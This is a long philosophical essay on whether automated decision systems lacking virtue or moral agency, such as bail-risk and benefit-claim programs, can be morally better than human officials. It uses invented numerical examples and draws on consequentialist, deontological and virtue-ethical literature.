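# Whether automated systems without virtue or moral agency can be morally better than human decision-makers

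## The question and the argument from better outcomes

Automated systems now drive cars and estimate how likely a defendant is to break the law while awaiting trial. Most philosophers deny that such systems have a character or a conscience. Yet the systems seem to do less harm in some of these tasks than the people who did the work before them. This raises the questions of whether better results can make a system morally better than those people, and whether such results would justify replacing them with the system.

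At a bail hearing after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. The decision depends largely on a prediction about what the defendant would do if released. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues note in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018) that judges make millions of these decisions a year. Mullainathan, an economist who co-wrote the paper, describes a system in which different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently, and in which many high-risk people go free while low-risk people sit in jail.

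Suppose someone offers the court a program that turns the facts of each case into a risk score and releases or detains the defendant accordingly. In this invented example, the court hears 10,000 cases a year. Its judges jail 3,000 defendants, and 1,000 of the 7,000 they release commit a crime before trial. With the program, the court would jail 2,500 defendants, and 900 of the 7,500 it released would commit a crime before trial. There would be 500 fewer people in jail and 100 fewer offenders. Should the court switch, even though the program does not understand what jail is?

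The program in this example is easy to favor because it reduces both crime and jailing. If a program reduced crime by jailing more people, the court would first have to decide how many months in jail are worth one burglary prevented. Whether any real program does as well as this one is an empirical question.

### What "morally better" can apply to

Someone who calls the program morally better than the judges might be talking about character, acts, outcomes, or arrangements for making decisions. A judge's character may be patient and fair-minded, or lazy and vindictive. An act is something like releasing a particular defendant. Outcomes are the results, such as the year's total of crimes and detentions. An arrangement is a practice such as leaving bail to judges rather than to a program or a coin.

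A decision can easily turn out better or worse than the character of the person who made it would suggest. For example, a conscientious judge can jail a harmless man, and a spiteful judge who jails a man out of dislike can happen to prevent a murder.

In *Ethics*, his introduction to moral philosophy, William Frankena separates judgments that acts are right, wrong or obligatory from judgments that persons, motives and traits are good, vicious, saintly or blameworthy. He observes that a "good deed" can mean one with a good motive or one with good consequences. Loose talk about good machines often relies on the same ambiguity.

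Frankena also writes that cars, paintings and forms of government can be good or bad, but are generally not the kinds of things that can be *morally* good or bad. This makes it awkward to call an arrangement morally better. If a way of deciding bail is like a form of government in this respect, then the program may be better than the judges only in the sense in which one car is better than another.

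Other writers allow a wider range of things to be judged by their consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* includes practices and institutions, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Act and Rule Utilitarianism* includes laws and policies. In *Direct Consequentialism Unlimited*, Pettit refers to his earlier argument that it is hard to avoid judging "non-agential alternatives" such as institutions by their consequences.

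The word "morally" may not matter much here. Frankena himself held that nonmoral good helps determine what is morally right to do. So even if the program is only a better instrument, the court has a reason to use it, and the court's choice is an act that can be morally right or wrong.

Ethical theories differ, roughly, in which of these objects they treat as most basic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* defines consequentialism as the view that normative properties depend only on consequences. Classic utilitarianism, one form of this view, holds that an act is right if and only if it produces a greater balance of good over bad than anything else the agent could have done.

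Deontologists judge choices by criteria other than their outcomes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), the most familiar versions of deontology forbid some choices however good their effects. On these views, a surgeon may not kill one healthy patient and use his organs to save five others. Philosophers call such a rule a constraint.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) describes a virtue as a character trait, a well-entrenched disposition to notice, feel, choose and act in characteristic ways and to accept certain considerations as reasons. Virtue ethicists explain other moral notions in terms of virtue and resist defining virtue as whatever trait yields good results or reliable obedience to duty.

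The same entry compares the three approaches using a case in which someone plainly needs help. A utilitarian will say that helping maximizes well-being, a deontologist that it follows a moral rule such as the Golden Rule, and a virtue ethicist that it would be charitable or benevolent. They all recommend helping, and none of them has to treat consequences as irrelevant. The philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper, whose comments on a robot appear in Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), guessed that most moral philosophers would expect any plausible theory to give consequences at least some weight. They disagree about how much else counts.

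### Systems that are not moral agents

A moral agent is a being that can act for moral reasons and that others can hold accountable for its actions. A non-agential system makes or carries out decisions without being a moral agent. Engineers use "AI agent" for software that carries out tasks with some independence, so a system can be an AI agent in their sense and still be non-agential in the sense used here.

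The best-known classification of ethical agents comes from James Moor's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*. Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, used the term "ethical agent" broadly. His lowest category, ethical impact agents, covers any agent whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. A digital watch qualifies if it gets its owner to appointments on time. Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations built into their design, usually for safety or security, as in a device that warns pilots when they are near the ground.

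Explicit ethical agents can identify and process ethical information across a variety of situations and work out a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. Moor's example is the robots in Isaac Asimov's stories, which consult laws against harming humans before they act. Full ethical agents also make ethical judgments and can often justify them, but they also have consciousness, free will and intentionality (mental states that are about something). Normal adult humans are his main example.

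The bail program is certainly an ethical impact agent. It might also be an implicit one, if its designers built in a safeguard such as a bar on detention for trivial charges. It does not seem to be an explicit one, because it processes charges, dates and past convictions, and nothing in it represents the wrong of jailing a harmless person.

Some real machines have a better claim. Alan Winfield, the roboticist who wrote the Robohub piece, describes a robot that simulates the consequences of each possible next action, then selects one by fixed rules for minimizing harm. He classes it as an explicit ethical agent, but also calls it an "ethical zombie" because it cannot choose how to behave or justify its decisions afterwards. It is unclear how far such a robot differs from a very elaborate warning device. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, Moor (2007) allowed that the difference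 between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be only a matter of degree.

By the definition above, even explicit ethical agents are non-agential. Moor thought that they could act *from* ethics and not merely in accordance with it, which would meet half of the definition. He also wrote that we could hold such a robot causally responsible for what it did, and then repair or reprogram it. But people treat a faulty lift the same way, and this falls well short of holding someone to account, which the other half of the definition requires. Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, goes further and argues against Moor that the "weaker" kinds are not agents at all. Philosophers still dispute what counts as a moral agent, but on most accounts the bail program falls far short.

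If the program is not a moral agent, it is amoral rather than immoral. Frankena points out that "moral" means morally good when its opposite is "immoral", and belonging to morality when its opposite is "nonmoral". A judge who jails people she knows to be harmless is immoral because moral standards apply to her and she flouts them. A program that jails the same people does them the same harm, but it is not cruel.

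Moor describes some machines as unethical, and even as having a "built in vice". One of his examples is a computer that sends spam because of a virus. Another is an imaginary date-comparing program with the millennium bug, which he counts as an ethical impact agent before 2000 and an unethical one afterward. The classification changes because the program's effects change, not because the program becomes wicked. Similarly, a program that keeps 500 people out of jail has a good effect but does not show them mercy.

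### The argument

The case for the bail program can now be set out in steps. It is an instance of a general argument, the argument from better outcomes:

1. One can rank ways of making decisions by their outcomes, whatever produces those outcomes.
2. This system's outcomes are better than those of the people it would replace.
3. Nothing else about the system or its use outweighs that difference.

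So the deployer, meaning the person or institution that would put the system in the role, ought to deploy it.

Premise 1 concerns arrangements for making decisions. It attributes no kindness or fairness to the program, so the program's lack of both does not by itself count against the premise. Consequentialists can defend the premise because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, most of them offer their principle as a standard of rightness, not as a method for reaching decisions. The laws of physics govern the flight of a golf ball, but golfers need not calculate forces while planning a shot. Similarly, outcomes can determine which decisions are right even if nobody calculates outcomes while deciding. People can then use the standard to choose among decision procedures, and one procedure can be better than another even if whatever runs it never considers consequences.

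Moor supports a similar thought with chess. A chess program plays without consciousness, and what matters is that it receives adequate information and processes it well. Moor suggests that the same may be true of ethics. One reply is that chess has an agreed measure of success, since a player who checkmates the opponent has won regardless of the player's mental state. The three families of theory disagree about whether success in ethics consists only of good results.

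Still, premise 1 is a weaker assumption than it may seem. A deontologist can agree that ways of deciding bail can be ranked by their outcomes but deny that the ranking determines which one we should use.

Premise 2 is largely a factual claim, but the facts are hard to get. Kleinberg and colleagues note that crime outcomes can be observed only for defendants whom judges released, so nobody can tell from court records what the jailed defendants would have done. The premise also depends on a view about which outcomes are better. Suppose that the program's remaining mistakes fall almost entirely on the residents of one district, while the judges' mistakes are spread across the city. A classical utilitarian cares about this difference only to the extent that it changes the total of benefits and harms. Other consequentialists include fairness, or extra concern for the worst off, in how they rank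 outcomes, and could reasonably prefer the judges given the same figures.

Premise 3 covers all the other considerations, and there are many. Perhaps defendants are owed a hearing before someone who can understand them. Perhaps it matters that a person answers for each decision, or that the decision rests on the right reasons. A critic who raises one of these points need not think it decisive. It may be a pro tanto reason, one that always counts against using the program but can be outweighed. To defeat the argument, it would have to outweigh the difference of 500 detentions and 100 offenders, which is large.

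Strict constraints, by contrast, still hold when breaking them would produce better outcomes. A surgeon who may not kill a healthy patient to save five people may not do so to save six. If using the program broke such a constraint, better figures would not justify using it, so premise 3 must also be read as denying that the program's use breaks one.

### Superiority and deployment

The argument supports the conclusion that the system is morally superior only in a limited sense. If the argument's first two premises are true, leaving bail to the program has better outcomes than leaving it to the judges, but this gives no reason to think that the program has a better character. Whether we ought to deploy the program is a separate question, because someone can accept that it would have better outcomes, whether or not they call that moral superiority, and still object to deploying it.

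Moor argued that judging a decision-maker's competence is only part of the assessment, since we must also ask whether it is appropriate to use that decision-maker in the situation. A robot may be competent to decide what a woman should have for her next meal, but she would probably still wish to decide for herself, and she would be justified. But where people are too biased or incompetent to be fair and efficient, Moor thought there might be a good ethical argument for replacing them with machines. His example was the distribution of aid after Hurricane Katrina, where he judged the human relief effort incompetent.

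Unlike the diner, a defendant would not lose a choice to the program, because a judge already decides between jail and release. Whatever is wrong with taking that decision from the judge must be something other than the defendant's loss of a choice.

Moor would also have asked for a different kind of evidence of competence. Because people disagree about ethics, he thought the most convincing test of a robot's ethical decisions would be to assess the justifications it offered for them. A risk score comes with no moral justification, so Moor's test could not be applied to the program even if it had the better record on crime and detention.

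It can also be right to use an automated system that is not morally better than human decision-makers. Suppose that no judge sits at weekends, so everyone arrested on a Friday night stays in jail until Monday. A program with a somewhat worse record than the judges might still be worth using on Saturdays.

Even some consequentialists would hesitate to move from "better" to "ought". Scalar consequentialists, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, rank acts as better or worse and can decline to say which are absolutely right or wrong. On a related, contrastive view, what one ought to do depends on the alternatives being compared. For example, one ought to give $1,000 to charity rather than $100, but not rather than $10,000.

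The contrastive view fits the bail case fairly well. The invented figures compare the program with judges as they now are. Perhaps the court ought to adopt the program when the alternative is carrying on as before, but not when the alternative is giving judges the score and letting them decide, or training them better. To show that the court ought to deploy the program, full stop, a defender of the argument must also compare it with those options.

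## Whether outcomes can rank something that is not an agent

Premise 1 of the argument from better outcomes is that one can rank ways of making decisions by their outcomes, whatever produces those outcomes. People often rank acts this way. But a critic may doubt that a moral ranking of programs makes sense, because a program is not an act and does not act in the sense that a judge does.

In another invented example, a government office receives 10,000 claims for a disability benefit each year. Its officials make 800 errors, and a program would make 500. Every error is a refusal of someone who was entitled to the money. If premise 1 is true, the office can call the program a better way of deciding claims, and treat this as morally important, without supposing that the program cares about anyone.

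### Judging everything by its consequences

Most consequentialists start from acts. Rule consequentialists, as the philosopher Toby Ord explains in *How To Be a Consequentialist About Everything* (2008), first look for the set of rules whose widespread adoption would have the best outcome, then call an act right if it complies with those rules. In his paper *Evaluative Focal Points*, Shelly Kagan uses that term for the things, such as acts or rules, that a theory might assess directly by their consequences.

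Kagan saw no good reason to assess just one kind of thing by its consequences. In a passage that Ord quotes, he wrote that the most plausible consequentialism would assess everything directly, and he listed atoms, the weather, sewer systems and suns among the candidates. Derek Parfit included the climate and the colour of our eyes. Philip Pettit and Michael Smith called the view global consequentialism. They held that the right thing in any category is the best one, meaning the one that maximizes value.

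A program that decides benefit claims is an easy case for this view. It resembles a sewer system, which people build for a purpose and which can leave a city healthy or sick, though nobody considers it kind. The decision to use the program is also a policy, and *Types of Utilitarianism*, an online introduction, lists policies alongside actions and rules as things whose rightness may depend only on their consequences. Before this idea had its name, Jeremy Bentham held that motives are good or bad only because they tend to produce pleasure or pain. If even a motive gets its value from its effects, it is hard to see why a machine's effects would count only if it had motives.

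Ord points out that such assessments are incomplete until we say what the thing is doing. Kagan had noticed this about rules, which have no results until people teach, accept, mock or flout them. Similarly, it makes little sense to ask which climate is best without saying whether it is for Oxford or for the whole world. Ord therefore ranks things within a role. On his account, x is better than y in a role if and only if the outcome would be better with x in that role than with y in it.

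In the benefits office, then, the program has no rank apart from the role it is given. It might do better than the officials at approving straightforward claims, but worse at making the final decision on every claim. Saying that the program is morally better than the officials is at best shorthand for a claim about one of these roles.

The comparison also has to be between genuine alternatives. Ord shows why by comparing the Holocaust with the scratching of his finger, both in the role of happening. Suppose he does not scratch his finger. The outcome with the Holocaust is then actual history, while the outcome with the scratching is actual history plus the scratching, which is very slightly worse. So the formula ranks the scratching below the Holocaust. Ord prefers to fix this by comparing two things only if having either one in the role would mean not having the other. Pettit builds a similar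 condition into consequentialism itself, which he takes to rank mutually exclusive possibilities.

A benefits office can have officials decide every claim, have a program decide every claim, or have the program approve claims and officials review every proposed refusal. These arrangements are alternatives, but the officials and the program themselves are not, because the office can employ officials and run a program at the same time.

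Being the best candidate for a role does not guarantee that one should fill it. Ord imagines that Maxwell's killing Helen would have less bad consequences than his killing anyone else. Helen is then the best person for Maxwell to kill, but it does not follow that he ought to kill her, because it would be better to kill nobody. Similarly, a program might be the best available tool for finding fraud in claimants' private messages, but the office might still do better not to search them.

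Global consequentialists disagree about whether things other than acts can be right, or only good. Pettit and Smith speak of the right motives and the right rules. Parfit says only that some motives or climates are best, and uses "ought" only for what people do. Ord leaves the question open. He thinks the claim that Oxford ought to have had a temperate climate in the 18th century makes sense, but observes that such obligations do not seem to belong to anyone in particular.

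The argument from better outcomes does not depend on resolving this dispute. The only evaluative term in premise 1 is "better", and the "ought" in the conclusion applies to the deployer, not the program. *Ord on Global Consequentialism* (2009), a blog post about these ideas, makes the related point that evaluating virtues or rules by their consequences requires only an axiology, a theory of which outcomes are better than others. Every consequentialist already has one. So someone who thinks that only acts can be right can still accept premise 1.

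*Global consequentialism* (Greaves, 2020) defends global consequentialism against what it describes as the most common objection, that the theory is inconsistent. The best motives can lead someone to perform an act that is not the best one, and the theory then seems to approve of the motives while condemning the act. This objection seems weaker against a benefits office than against a person. A person cannot easily keep her motives and also act against them, but the office can keep using the program, admit that a particular refusal was wrong, and reverse it on appeal.

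### Artifacts as moral factors

A person can assess artifacts morally without being a consequentialist. Some philosophers of technology do so by calling artifacts moral agents. Bruno Latour observed that a police officer, a street sign and a speed bump can all enforce the same rule against speeding through a crowded neighbourhood, and he counted all three as agents. Brey (2014), in *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, agrees that artifacts affect how people behave and what happens to them. But he thinks calling a speed bump an agent obscures what is special about people, because a speed bump has no beliefs or intentions and nobody can reason with it.

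Brey's alternative is structural ethics, the moral study of networks made up of people and things. He calls anything in a network that helps determine a moral outcome, or people's moral behaviour, a moral factor. A factor is positive if it helps to uphold a moral principle and negative if it works against one. It can also be intentional, like a speed bump installed to slow cars, or accidental, like a pothole that happens to slow them.

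Brey wants structural ethics to evaluate arrangements and recommend improvements, as well as explain how they work. To judge whether a surveillance system in a public space protects privacy, an investigator would look at the cameras, the software, the operators, the protocols they follow and the room they work in. A similar study of the benefits office would cover the claim form and the appeals staff as well as the program. If the form confuses people with poor eyesight, it causes some of the 800 errors, and replacing the officials will not remove those errors.

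This supports part of premise 1. Brey aims to redesign networks "so as to generate better moral outcomes", which makes sense only if some arrangements produce better outcomes than others, even when many of their parts are not agents. He also holds only the people involved responsible for those outcomes. However, he measures each factor against a particular principle and offers no formula for combining the results. The program might be a positive factor relative to accuracy and a negative one relative to equal treatment. To reach an overall ranking, the office also needs a view about how much each principle matters.

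### Geach on good machines and good events

In *Good and Evil*, the British philosopher Peter Geach objects to this way of talking about goodness. He distinguishes predicative adjectives from attributive ones. "Red" is predicative, because a red book is a book and is red. "Big" is attributive, because if a big flea were a flea and also big, it would be a big animal.

Geach argues that "good" is always attributive. If I can see that a distant object is red, and a keener-sighted but colour-blind friend can see that it is a car, together we can work out that it is a red car. We could not work out that it is a good car by one of us learning that it is good and the other that it is a car. So there is "no such thing as being just good or bad", only good or bad cars, stomachs, burglars and so on, and the qualities that make a stomach good are not those that make a burglar good.

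Something can also be good as one kind of thing without being good as another. Geach notes that a chess move is a human act, but that a good chess move is not necessarily a good human act. Similarly, a program that decides claims accurately is a good claims program, but it does not follow that it is morally good, or morally better than a person. A program that excels at finding technical grounds for refusing valid claims would be good of its kind, but it would be bad to install it.

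A defender of premise 1 can agree so far. But Geach also says that we cannot sensibly call an event good or bad, because the word "event" is too empty to supply a standard of goodness. His example is the murder of Caesar, which was bad for Caesar as a living organism but a good fate for a man who wanted people to worship him. We can also ask whether the murderers acted well or badly, but Geach thinks it makes no sense to ask whether the murder was good or bad simply as an event. If he is right, it may also make no sense to claim that a year of decisions turned out better under the program.

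One reply is that "good" and "bad" are sometimes predicative. People who call a nerve gas a terrible thing do not mean that it is defective as a nerve gas, and it is not obvious what other noun they have in mind. Geach would answer that either "thing" stands in for a more descriptive noun or the phrase has no meaning. Philosophers have not settled the matter. Danielsson was still defending Geach's claim against objections some fifty years after Geach made it.

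In a less ambitious reply, one can accept Geach's claim that "good" needs a noun and supply one. The phrase "way of deciding benefit claims" sets a standard, since the point of deciding claims is to pay the people who are entitled. The office can then say that the program is better than the officials as a way of deciding claims, without calling either simply good.

The moral assessment then applies to the office's choice to install the program. Geach holds that calling something a good A guides only people who happen to want an A, but that calling an act good or bad can guide anyone, because everybody has to choose how to act. Installing the program is a human act, and its effects on disabled people who need money are surely relevant to whether the act is good.

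Geach's treatment of Caesar also allows that things can be bad *for* someone. If the program wrongly refused only people the officials would also have refused, it would be better for 300 claimants and worse for none, and the office could say so without calling any event good. If the program also refused people the officials would have paid, the office would have to weigh their losses against other people's gains. Geach's remarks about language do not show how to do that, or that it is impossible.

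Ranking characters by outcomes is much harder to defend. McElwee (2019), in *The Ambitions of Consequentialism*, argues that consequentialist assessments of things other than acts are most plausible as claims about reasons for action. He thinks a consequentialist treatment of other ethical concepts is implausible because they concern what there is reason to feel. When we call an official kind or honest, we are partly saying that she merits admiration or trust. Calling the program a better way of deciding claims means that the office has a reason to use it, and its lower number of errors can supply that reason without giving anyone grounds to admire it.

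A global consequentialist could still argue that a program can have better motives than an official. Parfit used "motives" to cover dispositions as well as desires, and a program has dispositions of a sort, such as a tendency to approve claims that include a specialist's report. One could rank these against the official's dispositions by their effects. But global consequentialists also rank climates by their effects, and we do not consider a climate virtuous because its effects are good.

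### Foot on better states of affairs

Philippa Foot, who helped to revive virtue ethics in the 20th century, doubted that the phrase "the best state of affairs" could be used as utilitarians use it. In her essay *Utilitarianism and the Virtues*, she denied that we can call one outcome morally better than another without reference to the virtue of benevolence. In *The Grammar of Goodness*, an interview with Voorhoeve (2009), she said that she could not reason securely with concepts like this, whereas virtues and vices made sense to her. According to Voorhoeve, Foot wanted to return talk of good states of affairs to its everyday use, which is to describe the kinds of things a benevolent person should want.

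This is a real restriction, because benevolence is only one virtue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018) reports Foot's view that charity requires us to aid others, but not by violating anyone's right to non-interference. In two of her examples, a man driving a jeep along the seashore can save five people from an incoming tide. To reach them, he has to leave behind one person he was about to save (Rescue I) or run one person over (Rescue II). Foot thought he may do the first but not the second. Five people live and one dies either way, so a ranking that counts only deaths cannot explain the difference.

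At the benefits office, a benevolent person would want fewer disabled people to go without money. Foot could agree that 500 wrongful refusals are better than 800 in that sense, but she would deny that this makes the program's outcome better from the point of view of morality as a whole. A just person might object to how the program achieves its accuracy, for instance if it relies on records that claimants gave to their doctors in confidence.

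Consequentialists can reply that premise 1 requires only benevolence. If a benevolent person would prefer 500 wrongful refusals to 800, then there is a ranking, and objections from justice can come in under premise 3. The benevolent person can be the minister who chooses between the program and the officials, rather than whoever decides the claims. I think this reply succeeds, but it makes premise 1 more modest. Someone who relies on it cannot also say that the ranking already expresses what morality requires.

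A bolder reply to Foot is that the value of outcomes explains benevolence, not the other way round. A benevolent person wants people to have food and shelter because these are good for them. The philosopher Julia Driver goes further and defines virtues as traits that tend to have good consequences. Foot can agree that food is good for hungry people, but she doubts it follows that some state of affairs is morally best, and Driver's definition assumes that it does.

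Some consequentialists would also appeal to intuition here, since it may seem strange to forbid anyone to bring about the best outcome. Hurley, in *Why Consequentialism’s “Compelling Idea” Is Not*, argues that it is not at all intuitive that promoting the best outcome is always permissible, and that opponents of consequentialism therefore have no initial burden of proof. Premise 1 is weaker than the idea Hurley rejects, because an office could rank the program first and still conclude that it may not use it.

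### Which errors count for more

So far, every wrongful refusal has counted the same. Suppose now that the officials' 800 errors fall evenly across the 10,000 claimants, so that each faces an 8 percent risk, but 400 of the program's 500 errors fall on a group of 1,000 claimants, perhaps people whose symptoms come and go. The program then wrongly refuses 40 percent of this group and only about 1 percent of everyone else.

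Let *w* be the weight of an error in this group relative to an error outside it. The officials make 80 errors in the group and 720 elsewhere, for a weighted total of 720 + 80*w*. The program's total is 100 + 400*w*. The program is better when 100 + 400*w* < 720 + 80*w*, which simplifies to 320*w* < 620, so *w* must be below about 1.94.

| Weight of an error in the group (*w*) | Officials' total | Program's total | Better arrangement |
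|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 500 | Program |
| 1.5 | 840 | 700 | Program |
| 2 | 880 | 900 | Officials |
| 3 | 960 | 1,300 | Officials |

An office that weights all errors equally will prefer the program by a wide margin, while one that gives double weight to errors in the group will narrowly prefer the officials. More testing of the program would not resolve this disagreement, because the two offices accept the same figures.

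Even a classical utilitarian would count these errors for more if people in the group were poorer, since losing the benefit might get them evicted but only inconvenience others. Consequentialists who give extra weight to the worst off could choose a high *w* even if every refusal caused equal suffering.

Other people object to the inequality itself and might add a penalty for each percentage point of difference between the two error rates. The difference is zero with the officials and about 39 points with the program, so the officials would rank higher if each point counted for more than about 7.7 errors. Under the weighted totals, additional errors always make the result worse, however high *w* is, but this penalty can reverse that. If each point counted for more than 90 errors, the office would have to count 90 additional wrongful refusals outside the group as an improvement, because they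 would narrow the gap by one point.

Errors also differ in how much damage they do. *What Global Consequentialism Isn't* (2009), a blog post about Kagan's paper, reports his point that we would not simply want the rules that most often lead to right acts, since one disastrous act may far outweigh a handful of mildly harmful ones. Similarly, if most of the officials' errors delayed a payment by a week, while most of the program's errors made someone lose their home, the officials might have the better record even if they made more errors.

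The table leaves out a third arrangement, in which officials would decide the claims of the 1,000 people in the group and the program would decide the rest. If both remained as accurate as before, there would be 180 errors, with a weighted total of 100 + 80*w*, which is lower than either of the other totals for any positive *w*. An office that asked only whether the program was better than the officials would not consider this arrangement. To use it, the office would need to identify the group in advance, and it might have to justify giving its members a different procedure.

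### Expected and actual outcomes

The office has to choose before it knows how many errors the program will make. Ord's formula refers to the outcome that *would* occur, which nobody can be sure of in advance. Many consequentialists instead rank options by their expected outcomes, multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results.

Suppose that each year the program has a 90 percent chance of making 300 errors and a 10 percent chance of making 2,300 because of a fault. The expected number is 0.9 × 300 + 0.1 × 2,300, or 500. If all errors count equally, the program has a better expected outcome than officials who reliably make 800. But if the fault occurs in the first year, the actual outcome will be almost three times as bad as the officials'. Someone who judges by actual outcomes would then say that using the program that year was a mistake, though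 she might excuse the people who chose it.

Expected outcomes are a better basis for deciding whether to deploy the program, because the office can act only on the evidence it has. But the ranking then depends on whose evidence we use. The company that sold the program may know about the fault when the office does not. The office can later use actual outcomes to correct its estimates, but only slowly. There is a nine in ten chance that it will see 300 errors in the first year, and it may then conclude that the program is even better than it had hoped.

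People also don't have to rank options by the average. An office that especially wanted to avoid a year with 2,300 wrongful refusals could reasonably keep the officials, even though it expected them to make more errors. Its attitude to risk is then one of the values that affect the ranking, along with *w*.

### Respect and fair procedure as outcomes

Suppose that the officials interview every claimant and that the program interviews nobody. Should the office count the missing interviews among the program's outcomes?

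A ranking by outcomes should certainly count the effects of interviewing claimants. Without an interview, some may feel humiliated, or may not understand the decision well enough to appeal. It is less clear whether the ranking should count an interview that doesn't change how anyone feels or fares. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* explains that one can rank outcomes along different dimensions, such as overall goodness or goodness for the agent, and that each ranking yields a different version of act consequentialism. So a consequentialist can treat a fair hearing as valuable in itself. Brey treats justice similarly. He says that a computer network that gives all its users equal bandwidth has a better moral result than one that gives some of them extra at random.

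Giving interviews even a small value could change the ranking. With all errors weighted equally, the program avoids 300 wrongful refusals, but 10,000 people lose an interview. The officials therefore rank higher if one lost interview is more than 3 percent as bad as one wrongful refusal.

But if any objection can count as an outcome, premise 1 becomes trivial. Someone who thinks that only humans should decide claims could list "a machine decided" as a terrible outcome, and someone who admires machines could list it as a splendid one. Both could accept premise 1 and still disagree as much as before. Premise 3 would add nothing, because the ranking would already include every consideration.

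The problem is worst for values that refer to a particular agent. We could describe the surgeon who refuses to kill one patient to save five as ranking outcomes in which *she* kills someone below outcomes in which other people die. This turns a constraint into a ranking, but one that differs for each person. The claim that the program has better outcomes could then be true for one deployer and false for another, even if both agreed about everything that would happen to the claimants. Pettit avoids this by defining consequentialism as a theory that ranks possibilities from a neutral perspective.

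Premise 1 keeps its content if the ranking includes only things that happen to people and that matter equally whoever causes them. A lost interview can count under this rule. If it is bad for a claimant to go unheard, it is bad whether an official or a program is responsible, and the office could accept some lost interviews this year to prevent more next year. The surgeon's concern that she should not be the one who kills cannot count, so a critic has to raise it under premise 3.

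Some people will think this misdescribes what is wrong with denying someone a hearing. If the office owes a hearing to a particular claimant, giving hearings to two other people does not meet that obligation. A critic who holds this view should also raise the objection under premise 3, where the office cannot answer it simply by pointing to a better total.

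## What virtue is, and whether its absence shows in decisions

A program that decides benefit claims can have good effects without being virtuous, just as a climate can. But a critic who wants officials to keep deciding the claims might say that virtue matters partly because virtuous people decide better. If so, the program's lack of virtue will lead to errors that the office can count. If not, a program could decide every claim exactly as a virtuous official would, and the critic would need another reason to object to its lack of virtue.

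### Behaving virtuously and being virtuous

Aristotle observed in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that a person can write something grammatical by chance, or because somebody told her what to write. She is a grammarian only if she writes it from her own knowledge of grammar. Virtue is similar but requires more than knowledge. A just act is one that a just person would do, and almost anyone can do one. To act as a just person does, a person must know what she is doing, choose the act for its own sake, and act from a firm and unchangeable character.

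Suppose two officials each approve a valid claim. One wants the claimant to get what the law entitles her to, and the other fears an audit. Both did what a just person would do, but the frightened official did not act out of justice. Aristotle contrasted virtue with crafts, where we need to look only at the quality of the product. An office that cares only about correct payments is in effect treating deciding claims as a craft.

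The philosophers Mihaela Constantinescu and Roger Crisp apply Aristotle's distinction to social robots that use machine learning, such as those that keep lonely people company. They argue that these robots can behave virtuously but cannot be virtuous, at least with current or foreseeable technology. On their reading of Aristotle, a virtuous agent performs the right actions, with the right feelings, in the right way.

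The condition about feelings is the easiest to apply, because they think AI systems have no feelings. But they expect defenders of moral machines to call this requirement too demanding and too human-centred, so they set it aside and try to reach the same conclusion by looking at what virtuous people do.

Constantinescu and Crisp ask whether a robot can perform right actions, or any actions at all. They imagine a child standing in the path of a vehicle. A person might push the child to safety on purpose, or a stone rolling down a mountainside might do it by accident. A robot seems to them more like the person than the stone if it has a general instruction to protect children and has to work out on the spot what that requires. They allow that AI systems may soon meet Aristotle's requirements of knowledge and choice, but they deny that a robot could have a firm character, since we can judge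 character only by considering someone's life as a whole.

Firmness is a surprising place to draw the line. A program that nobody alters can treat the same claim the same way on Monday morning and Friday night, which few officials could promise. If firmness only means stability, a program can have more of it than people do. Constantinescu and Crisp presumably mean that the stable thing has to be a character, with concerns that run through many parts of a life, whereas a claims program only handles claims. They also point in a footnote to Crisp's own example of a gangster called Ronnie, which counts against the requirement.

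They divide acting in the right way into acting for the right reasons and in the right circumstances. They think it is too simple to say that a machine merely follows rules, because neural networks often behave in ways nobody predicted. But a network still calculates its answer from its training data, whereas a virtuous person's reasons have become part of who she is, and she does not have to resist a wish to do otherwise. When the act is the same, whether this difference matters is a question about moral worth, and the difference does not affect how many claims the program gets right.

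A machine's lack of virtue might show in how it responds to circumstances. A virtuous person needs practical wisdom (Aristotle's *phronesis*), the ability to see what a particular situation calls for. Constantinescu and Crisp think that people acquire it by living through such situations, and that there is no fixed body of ethical truths on which engineers could train a network instead. A machine could have at most "functional" practical wisdom, which is competent behaviour without understanding.

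It is unclear how much Constantinescu and Crisp concede here. If a machine's functional practical wisdom always finds the right act, its lack of real practical wisdom never shows in its decisions. If it sometimes picks the wrong act, the machine does not reliably behave virtuously either, and the problem is no longer just what goes on inside it. They seem to lean towards the second view, since they say that we should put robots in social roles only with due caution or not at all.

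### Virtue as a trait with good effects

Julia Driver's account of virtue drops most of these conditions. Okamoto (2023), in *Clockwork Courage*, quotes her definition of a moral virtue as "a character trait that would systematically produce actual good under normal circumstances". The definition does not mention knowledge, feelings or motives, though it does exclude kind intentions that always backfire and single lucky results. Driver's best-known example is modesty, which she thinks requires people to underestimate their own merits. Modesty could not be a virtue if virtue required knowing all the relevant facts.

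A program that reliably pays the people who are entitled to payment meets much of Driver's definition. The remaining doubt is whether this tendency is a *character* trait. Good eyesight systematically helps lifeguards save swimmers, but we do not call it a moral virtue. Someone who credits the program with virtue has to explain why its accuracy is more like kindness than good eyesight.

Ohlhorst's *Virtues for AI* makes a weaker claim possible. He defines virtues very broadly, as excellent dispositions, and borrows a distinction from the theory of knowledge. A reliabilist virtue is a disposition that dependably produces something good, as an archer's skill dependably produces hits. A responsibilist virtue requires good motivation. Ohlhorst classes Driver's account as reliabilist. Because many philosophers are reluctant to call AI systems agents, he suggests that a cautious theorist could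 credit these systems only with reliabilist, "non-agential" virtues. The claims program could certainly have some of these. But a knife also has a virtue, sharpness, which Ohlhorst counts as practical rather than moral.

Okamoto argues for a stronger claim against opponents who start from the Aristotelian idea that virtues are the traits a human being needs to flourish. They conclude that a robot cannot have virtues because it has no happiness to aim at. On their view, an excellent robot is no more ethically excellent than an excellent hammer.

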